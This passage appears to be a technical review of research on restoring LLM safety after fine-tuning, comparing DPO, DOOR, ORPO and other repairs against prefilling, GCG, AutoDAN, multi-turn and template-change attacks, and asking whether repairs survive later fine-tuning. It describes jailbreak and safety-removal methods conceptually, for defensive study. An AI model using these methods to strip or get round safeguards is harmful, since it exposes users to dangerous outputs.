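Roughly, for a model that never complies after opening with a refusal,

ASR on plain requests = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation after that opening)

A plain test measures the probability that the model opens compliantly multiplied by the probability that it then continues harmfully, while a prefilling test supplies the opening and measures only the second probability. For example, if the original model opens compliantly 2% of the time and then continues harmfully 50% of the time, its ASR is 1%. If fine-tuning raises these rates to 98% and 90%, the ASR rises to 88%. A repair that restores only the opening lowers the ASR to 1.8%, which looks like a full recovery, but under prefilling the model still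 fails 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the original.

Harmful fine-tuning also changes the first tokens most. In the same study, six updates on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. This may be why a repair of ten updates can work well on plain requests.

One result suggests that repairing a model with a single refusal example can change more than the opening words of its responses. Zhang, He and colleagues tested this repair on models they had trained to begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. Restoring the opening words wouldn't have helped, because these models already opened with a refusal. Yet the repair lowered the ASR from 96.4% to 0% on Llama 3.1 and from 100% to 11.0% on Qwen 2.5. The models may have learned to stop after a short refusal, as the training example does. That wouldn't help against prefilling, because the prefilled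 response doesn't begin with a refusal.

### Why DPO may be poorly suited to refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO's gradient has two flaws. The first is that its weight on each pair fades early. Once the log-probability gap between the refusal and the harmful answer has grown by C nats, the weight is below e^(−βC), no matter how unlikely the refusal still is. The second flaw is likelihood displacement.

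The first flaw depends heavily on β. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.5, so the weight falls to 0.007 after a gain of 10 nats. At the common setting of 0.1, the weight would still be 0.27. Some of the weakness they measured in DPO may come from their choice of β.

Their evidence for the second flaw is more direct. After a harmful beginning, the DPO-trained model gave the words of a refusal an even lower probability than the original model did.

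Prefilling exposes another weakness, because DPO scores each answer as a whole. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a harmful answer's first token by 30 nats and leaves the later tokens unchanged. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, and the model almost never starts with that token. But if an attacker supplies it, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before training. Zhao and colleagues did find that DPO changed the model mainly in the first few tokens.

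### Training a model to refuse halfway through

Their alternative, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), replaces the comparison with two separate goals. With w for the refusal and l for the harmful answer, the loss is

L = −log π(w | prompt + start of l) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log(π(l)/ref(l)) )

The first term is supervised training on refusals, often with a random number of tokens from the harmful answer inserted before the refusal so that the model practises stopping partway through. The second term, negative preference optimization, makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model, and its effect on training weakens as the answer becomes less likely. Zhao and colleagues describe this as unlearning harmful knowledge, though a model can stop producing an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. They also mix in ordinary instructions to preserve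 other abilities.

They say that the first term raises the refusal's probability at a constant rate. This push also fades, as in any supervised training, but only once the refusal is likely. Supervised training also takes probability from every other answer, including harmful ones outside the data. At first the second term partly offsets this, because the probability it takes from one harmful answer moves to other answers.

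A weighted version, W-DOOR, concentrates on the words that turn an answer into a refusal. Each token of the refusal gets the weight

( π*(token) / ref(token) )^(1/τ)

where π* is an approximately ideal model and τ evens out the weights. In practice, a DPO-trained model can stand in for π*. If "cannot" has a probability of 0.8 under π* and 0.001 under the reference, then with τ = 5 its weight is about 3.8. A word that is equally likely under both has a weight of 1. A provider might want to use the original safe model as π*, but if its safety is shallow, it won't favour refusing much after a harmful beginning, so the weights would carry little information.

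### How DPO compared

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, neither of which had undergone harmful fine-tuning. GCG and AutoDAN automatically search for text that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to begin its response by complying. In the multi-turn test, a conversation moves gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with Llama first and Gemma second.

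| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 19.8 / 9.8 | 52.1 / 55.4 |
| SFT with harmful beginnings | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 13.6 / 2.0 | 51.1 / 50.5 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 13.8 / 4.8 | 52.1 / 44.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 9.5 / 1.5 | 48.9 / 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 8.8 / 2.0 | 44.7 / 34.7 |

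DPO's clearest disadvantage is under prefilling attacks, where SFT with harmful beginnings did far better without any preference term, though that training closely resembles the test. Neither method was trained on GCG attacks, and under these DPO matched SFT, while DOOR did about four points better than both. Training with harmful beginnings therefore seems to explain most of DOOR's resistance to prefilling, and DOOR's second term seems to explain much of its resistance to GCG.

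Zhao and colleagues ran DPO both with and without harmful beginnings in the training data and found that including them helped considerably. It is unclear from the table in their paper which version the DPO results come from. If they come from the version without harmful beginnings, the gap under prefilling is due to the data at least as much as to the loss.

Multi-turn attacks remained effective against almost every method. The scores are consistent with a test of only about 100 conversations per model, so most of the differences could be due to chance, though W-DOOR's 20-point improvement on Gemma probably isn't. The lowest multi-turn attack success rate on Llama, 21.3%, came from a method that alters the model's internal representations of harmful content, yet its prefilling rate was 33.8%, higher than DPO's. This result suggests that each kind of attack needs its own test, although Zhao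 and colleagues treat prefilling as a reliable indicator of general robustness.

They also report that DPO refused too many harmless requests, with an XSTest refusal rate of 45.6% on Llama, against 40.9% before training. All their XSTest figures match fractions of 450, the benchmark's total number of prompts, so the rate probably also counts correct refusals of the 200 unsafe prompts. If so, a perfect model would score 44%, and the rate is a poor measure of over-refusal.

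### Repaired models under prefilling

The two prefilling tests on repaired models come from one research group, which damaged Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it with LoRA on 15,000 benign instructions.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang et al., 2025) introduces a method that makes harmful answers less likely by moving the weights in directions that hardly affect ordinary tasks. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2025) introduces a method called targeted completion. The table shows results from both papers, in percent.

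| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain requests | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.4 | 47.4 |
| After benign fine-tuning | 25.5 | 78.4 |
| Vaccine | 21.3 | 71.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0 | 73.4 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1 | 69.3 |
| Curvature-aware repair | 3.0 | 63.0 |
| Targeted completion | 1.0 | 44.5 |

Testing only plain requests can overstate how much safety a repair restores. The curvature-aware repair removed over 90% of the harm added by fine-tuning on plain requests, but only half of it under prefilling. The gap was larger for Safe LoRA. Vaccine and SaLoRA are less useful comparisons because they protect a model before or during fine-tuning rather than repairing it afterwards.

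Targeted completion restored safety to the original model's level. It did three points better than the original, but that difference could be chance in a test of 384 requests. The original level was poor, so a fully restored model still fails almost half the time.

The recovery test may also have been easy. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues say their main experiments supply a full harmful opening, which gave the original Llama 3.1 a rate of 90.1%. But the 47.4% in the recovery test is close to their result with only four supplied tokens (47.5%), and the curvature study also used four. With a longer opening, the repaired model would probably do worse than 44.5%.

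Targeted completion lowered the rate with a full opening from 90.1% to 14.8% when applied to an undamaged Llama 3.1. This is a much larger improvement than it achieved on the fine-tuned model, even though the test appears to be harder. Benign fine-tuning may have left changes that the repair didn't reverse.

### How targeted completion works

The method needs the original chat model and its base version. On a damaged model it has two stages:

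1. Train the damaged model to match the original's token probabilities on mathematics problems, which undoes some of the general drift.
2. Train it on 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with mathematics problems, to match an exaggerated version of the original model, and penalize certain tokens in the harmful answers.

The exaggerated teacher scores each token as

1.2 × original's score − 0.2 × base model's score

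If the original model scores a refusing word at 5 and a complying word at 2, and the base model scores them at 2 and 5, the teacher scores them at 5.6 and 1.4. The refusing word's lead grows from 3 to 4.2, so the student learns a stronger form of whatever safety training had changed.

The method penalizes the 100 tokens whose probability is highest in the base model relative to the original model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues call these tokens "base-favored" and see them as places where safety training was left incomplete because its gradient weakens later in an answer. This explanation is doubtful, because a token that is more likely in the base model than in the original is one that safety training has already made less likely. If training had changed nothing, there would be no such tokens. They also became more common after targeted completion, which is consistent with training having made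 them less likely. A simpler explanation for the method's success is that it amplifies the original safety training and applies it throughout the answer.

### Changing the text around a request

Attackers can also change the template, the fixed text and markers that surround a user's request, often including a system prompt. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* tested this on a Llama 2 model damaged by fine-tuning on database tasks mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. Five methods repaired the model using its normal chat template. The table shows attack success rates (%) under that template and a minimal one.

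| Repair | Chat template | Minimal template |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, undamaged | 1.7 | 18.6 |
| Distillation from two teachers | 2.4 | 19.7 |
| Matching representations | 3.1 | 22.3 |
| Adding a safety vector | 6.3 | 24.1 |
| Token-weighted SFT | 6.3 | 36.4 |
| Restoring weights | 30.9 | 42.3 |

The paper correctly concludes that all the repairs depend on the prompt, but the original model's safety did too. Distillation brought the model back to within about a point of the original under both templates. Token-weighted SFT is more worrying because it looked nearly as good under the chat template but was twice as bad as the original under the other.

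The opposite mismatch is easier to avoid, because whoever repairs a model can at least train with the template its users will see. When the distillation repair used the minimal template but the model was tested with the chat template, ASR was still 26.0% after 6,500 training examples, compared with 1.8% when the templates matched.

Rewording a harmful request can also get a model to comply. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles. A small Qwen 2.5 model complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those rewritten in the most effective style. The researchers had not damaged this released model, so the weakness doesn't come from a failed repair.

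### What a DPO, ORPO or KTO repair would need

Two DPO variants from 2026 resisted jailbreaks well when used in ordinary safety training. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) weights a model's reasoning and final answer separately in the loss and reports more resistance than standard DPO. The variant in *Beyond Safe Answers* also kept attack success low on reasoning models. Neither study tested repair of a model damaged by harmful fine-tuning, but both suggest that DPO's usual weakness to jailbreaks isn't inevitable.

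Changing the training data is probably the easiest way to make the restored safety more robust. A deployer can take the first few tokens of a harmful answer from the damaged model, place them after the request, and train the model to prefer a refusal over the rest of that answer. DPO and ORPO can use this pair directly, and KTO can use the same two continuations by labeling the refusal desirable and the harmful one undesirable. ORPO might benefit most, because its supervised term would directly train the model to stop a harmful answer and refuse.

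Training data that include the first few tokens of harmful answers may cause over-refusal. These tokens can be as ordinary as "Here are some steps", and Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on them teaches a model to abandon harmless answers too. Adding harmless requests with helpful answers that begin the same way should reduce the problem.

Evaluations should test the repaired model and the original against the same attacks, using several lengths of supplied text. Four tokens defeated Llama 3.1 about half the time and a full opening nearly always, so testing only one length could make a repair look much better or worse than it is.

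## Does the restored safety survive further fine-tuning?

Safety gained through extra training can disappear after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. This has happened to models trained with SFT and with DPO, but those models had not been damaged and repaired first. In an experiment that used ORPO for repeated damage and repair, the repairs became less effective over successive rounds. Neither result shows which method makes the most durable repair.

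### What 100 harmless examples can undo

Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 extra safety training in three separate ways: SFT on 256 examples, SFT on about 10,000 examples, and DPO on safety preference pairs. Each lowered the attack success rate to 0%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a public set of everyday instructions. The table shows the attack success rate (%) before and after this fine-tuning.

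| Extra safety training | Before | Full, 100 samples | Full, 5,000 samples | LoRA, 100 samples | LoRA, 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 67.0 | 67.9 | – | – |

The paper doesn't state whether the DPO model was trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA. It was probably full fine-tuning, since no Llama model trained with LoRA on only 100 samples exceeded 24.5%.

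Guo and colleagues conclude that the fragility doesn't depend on the training method. They tested only one DPO model, which is weak evidence for that conclusion but does show that DPO doesn't automatically protect a model. The results aren't enough to rank DPO against SFT. DPO's 67.0% lies between the two SFT results, which are 26 points apart even though those models differ mainly in how much safety data they had. The training settings also differed, with SFT running for five passes over its data at a learning rate of 0.00002 and DPO for two passes at one twentieth of that rate.

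A durability test also needs a control, because the original model loses safety during further fine-tuning too. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to be less influenced by cues in a prompt, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions for 125 steps. The Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement, depending on the training method. But the original model had also become more susceptible to cues, and once the paper subtracted that change, none of the Gemma losses could be distinguished from random variation.

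In Llama, the rate rose by 69 points after 100 samples in the model with no extra safety training and by 67 in the DPO version, so DPO's added safety was lost about as fast as the original safety. The rate rose by 86 points in the version with 256 SFT examples, which ended up less safe than the model with no extra safety training. In Qwen 2.5, both SFT versions also ended up less safe than the model with no extra safety training (72.4% and 67.5%, against 63.6%).

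Restored safety may not survive further fine-tuning if the repair uses only a few refusals. A small amount of safety training can produce a perfect safety score and still leave the model worse off after its next update. However, the models in these experiments had not been harmfully fine-tuned before the safety training, and each result averages only two runs. The direct test would be to repair one damaged model with DPO, ORPO, KTO and SFT until all four versions have the same attack success rate, then fine-tune them and the original on the same harmless data.

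### LoRA slows the loss

LoRA protected the models well when there was little new data. With 5,000 samples, the rate in the Llama model with the most safety training rose to 31.2%, compared with 67.6% after full fine-tuning. Qwen held up better, with its three versions ending between 9% and 21%. Part of LoRA's advantage may come from learning less of the new data. Guo and colleagues measured safety and general ability, but not how well each model learned to follow the new instructions.

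They also tried Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization (ASAM), which steers training towards weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. On the Llama model with about 10,000 safety examples, ASAM limited the rate to 42.1% after 100 samples and 49.4% after 5,000. This improves on ordinary full fine-tuning, but the rate is still too high for the model to be released.

The reasoning behind ASAM is that refusals break because they are sensitive to small changes in a few directions of the weights. For a small change Δ, the shift in the model's refusals is roughly

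½ · (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …)

where aᵢ is how far Δ goes in direction i and λᵢ is the sensitivity in that direction. A large λ means that a small step can do a lot of damage. Yet the extra safety training had already lowered the largest λ by a factor of about 100 in most layers, and 100 harmless samples still broke the model. Low sensitivity before an update is therefore no guarantee of durability. Because the estimate of λ depends on how likely refusals are, a low value may also show only that the model currently refuses with confidence.

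### Five rounds of damage and repair

Zhang and colleagues damaged and repaired the same Llama 3.1 model five times, using ORPO throughout. Each time, they damaged it with their 390 dangerous questions and repaired it with the 950 pairs from safe-rlhf. Unsafety after repair tended to rise from round to round, while unsafety after damage tended to fall. General ability declined modestly, dropping after each round of damage and changing little after each repair.

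They merged every LoRA correction into the weights before training the next one. If W₀ is an original weight matrix, M a damaging correction and R a repairing one, the final matrix is

W₀ + M₁ + R₁ + M₂ + R₂ + … + M₅ + R₅

The model would return to its original state only if each repair exactly cancelled the harmful fine-tuning before it. This didn't happen even when Zhang and colleagues repaired the model with a reversed version of the dataset used to damage it. Those repairs worked best, but they also became less effective over successive rounds.

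It is less obvious why the damage weakened. After the first repair, the model was no safer than the original, so the same harmful data should have made it at least as unsafe as it did the first time. The model seems to have become less responsive to harmful training. One possible reason is that every round used the same questions and answers. ORPO mostly trains a model to imitate, and a model that has seen a harmful answer in an earlier round may already give it a fairly high probability, leaving less to learn. If so, an attacker with new questions would do more damage than these results suggest. Using different questions in every round would test this.

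Results were worse with hh-rlhf as the repair data. The first repair had little effect, as did later rounds of damage and repair. The unsafety score settled at about 77%, slightly above the 74% after the first round of damage. A weak repair may therefore stop working altogether when repeated.

The experiment measures how much the model's score changed over a full training run, but not how quickly the model broke. Speed matters for durability because a few examples can be enough. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues seriously damaged Llama 3.1 with LoRA using only 13 harmful examples, one per category. A repaired model might break after fewer examples than the original and still finish at the same score. Recording the score after 13, 65 and 390 examples would show whether it breaks sooner.

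The five-round experiment didn't include DPO or KTO. On Llama 3.1, a single DPO repair restored the most safety except when the harmful fine-tuning used LoRA or QLoRA, so ORPO's gradual decline may not predict how repeated DPO repairs would perform.

### DPO leaves the underlying ability in place

A DPO repair may not last, because DPO can suppress a behaviour without removing the parts of the model that produce it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) showed this in GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million parameters that tends to continue certain prompts with insults and obscenities.

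They looked at the model's feed-forward blocks, which sit in every layer and contain thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the model's internal state, the block adds

f(x · k₁) · v₁ + f(x · k₂) · v₂ + …

to that state. The function f gives a large number when x matches the key and a number near zero when it doesn't. The key therefore determines when a neuron fires, and the value determines what the neuron adds. Some values make obscene words more likely.

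Lee and colleagues trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Instead, small changes spread across the earlier layers moved x away from the keys that trigger those vectors. Multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten brought the score back up to 0.458 without changing the model's general fluency.

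This shows that the toxic neurons still worked, but the edit doesn't exactly reverse DPO. Multiplying a key by ten doesn't turn a negative match into a positive one, so the edit mainly amplifies the positive matches that remain. It would probably have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that toxic neurons explained only a small part of DPO's effect. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activity levels, which reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama. Most of the effect was the net result of slight shifts across all the neurons, nearly half of which moved towards toxicity.

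Yang, Sondej and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities and that a small disturbance anywhere in the model could bring them back. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by fine-tuning the models again. A change spread over many neurons could instead be harder to undo than one concentrated in a few, because a later update would have to reverse it in more neurons. Both studies were also of base models producing toxic language, which is different from models refusing dangerous requests.

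If the account carries over to repairs, DPO would bypass the compliance that harmful fine-tuning taught the model without removing it, and a later update could expose it again. The evidence doesn't show that SFT would be any better. Benign fine-tuning leaves a refusal signal in place, much as DPO leaves the behaviour it bypasses, so small changes that override existing behaviour may be typical of fine-tuning in general.

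Sinha and colleagues found that ORPO weakened features inside the model while DPO rotated them, but they didn't test whether either change survived further training. The weakening may simply reflect a broken model, because the ORPO run also reduced Llama's score for general conversation from 6.33 to 2.12 out of ten. It therefore doesn't show that ORPO's changes would last longer than DPO's.

### Do models drift back towards their pre-training?

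In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason for this fragility. They argue that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training because pre-training used far more data than later training. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to springs in a row, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one.

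Their theorem treats the model as a compressor of data, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Suppose a model has learned from a large data set and a small one, and someone adds a little new data. Compression of both older sets gets worse, at rates related by

loss on the small set ≈ k × loss on the large set

where k is the size of the large set divided by the size of the small one. The formula holds only up to a constant factor. If 950 repair answers have 100 tokens each and pre-training used 3 trillion tokens, k is about 32 million.

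That number shows why the theorem is hard to apply literally to a repair. The theorem describes a model trained on all the data sets together and assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. In practice, the training stages come one after another. Once pre-training ends, its data influence the model only through the weights, so the volume of that data doesn't keep pulling the model back.

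The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Ji and colleagues trained two base models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety dropped early and then levelled off. The early drop was steeper in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 4-billion and 0.5-billion versions. It was also steeper when a small model had had more pre-training.

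The models may have become less safe through ordinary learning of the new data, rather than by returning to their pre-training behaviour. Fine-tuning on unsafe answers would make any model less safe, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The decline may have levelled off only because the models had little safety left to lose.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier checkpoint than forward toward a later one. They saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected answers from each. Then they trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers, and earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but some differences were tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case). The two directions also used different texts, and the earlier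 checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

The results from Guo and colleagues only partly fit the elasticity hypothesis. As it predicts, a little extra safety training left Llama more fragile than none. Contrary to the hypothesis, though, Llama held up better after training on 10,000 safety examples than on 256. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 samples, all four versions of Llama ended between 67.6% and 74.8%, whatever their safety training. They may have been returning to a common starting point in pre-training, or they may equally have been learning from the new data, in which the assistant presumably answers nearly every request. Comparing their answers with those of the Llama 3.1 base model would help separate the two explanations.

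Adding some refusals to the new data should largely prevent the loss of safety if models are learning a habit of always complying. But if they drift back regardless of what the new data contain, even very clean data will eventually undo a repair.

### Making a repair last

Whoever runs the next fine-tuning has more ways to protect a repair than whoever made it. One approach limits how much the first few tokens of an answer can change, since that is where most safety training acts. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a loss for this in their work on shallow safety alignment. It multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient for each token by

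2 · [1 − σ( β · log(π(token)/safe(token)) )]

where safe(token) is the token's probability before the new fine-tuning. This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. With β = 2, it is only 0.04 after a gain of 2 nats, while with β = 0.1 it is still 0.90. A large β on the first few tokens and a small one on the rest therefore protects the opening of the answer and lets the model learn the remainder. It kept attack success low on Llama 2 even when the new data were harmful. For a repaired model, the probabilities in the formula should come from the repaired version, otherwise the loss would protect the damage.

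This method protects the opening refusal but doesn't make the safety deeper. Switching from SFT to DPO probably wouldn't either. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives that both methods learn mainly from the early tokens, because later tokens are predictable from the preceding ones and so contribute little to the gradient. Training on repair data in which the model stops partway through a harmful answer would address this more directly, but its effect on the durability of a repair still needs testing.

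Choosing the new data more carefully gives only limited protection. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the elasticity hypothesis to individual training samples and proposes selecting them by their gradients. Guo and colleagues tried two earlier selection methods of this kind, each time picking the 100 harmless samples that conflicted least with safety. One method lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning for all three versions of Llama they tested (from 76.2% to 52.7% for the original version). The other did worse than random selection on the version with the most safety training (70.6% against 63.4%), and no selection kept the rate below 52%.

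A provider can use LoRA, mix refusals into the customer's data and restrict the early tokens together. None of these measures helps a deployer who publishes the repaired weights, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it however they like.

### Retesting and repairing after every update

Even harmless updates can remove refusals, so a provider should retest the model after each update and before release, using the same questions, judge and settings. Giving the original model the same update and testing it too would show how much of any loss of safety is specific to the repair.

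The retest should cover harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because the attack success rate doesn't show whether a model has started refusing harmless prompts. In one case in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a model still refused every harmful prompt after fine-tuning, but its refusals of harmless prompts had risen from 2.8% to 15.6%.

Repairing a model again usually takes little data. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. When the fine-tuning had used LoRA, the repair changed scores on three general benchmarks by at most about two points. The repair was less reliable after full fine-tuning. In the models that had received about 10,000 safety examples beforehand, accuracy on the BoolQ reading test fell by 11 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen, so general ability also needs to be retested after a repair.

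*Spectral Unforgetting* describes a way to repair safety without safety data. It separates what fine-tuning changed in the weights into a structured part and a part that resembles random noise, then removes the noise-like part. Although the cutoff between them was set without looking at any safety results, the paper reports that safety largely recovered. The method needs the model from before fine-tuning, which a provider has. It is better suited to accidental losses of safety than to harmful fine-tuning, where the damage is part of what the model was meant to learn.

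The five rounds by Zhang and colleagues are a reason not to keep repairing the same model indefinitely. Their updates were all deliberately harmful, so a series of ordinary customer updates may do less harm. A provider that has kept the original model and the customer's data can avoid repeated repairs by retraining the original on the old and new data together, with some refusals mixed in, and repairing the result once if it fails the test. A deployer without the original can at least save the last version that passed and go back to it if a new repair fails.
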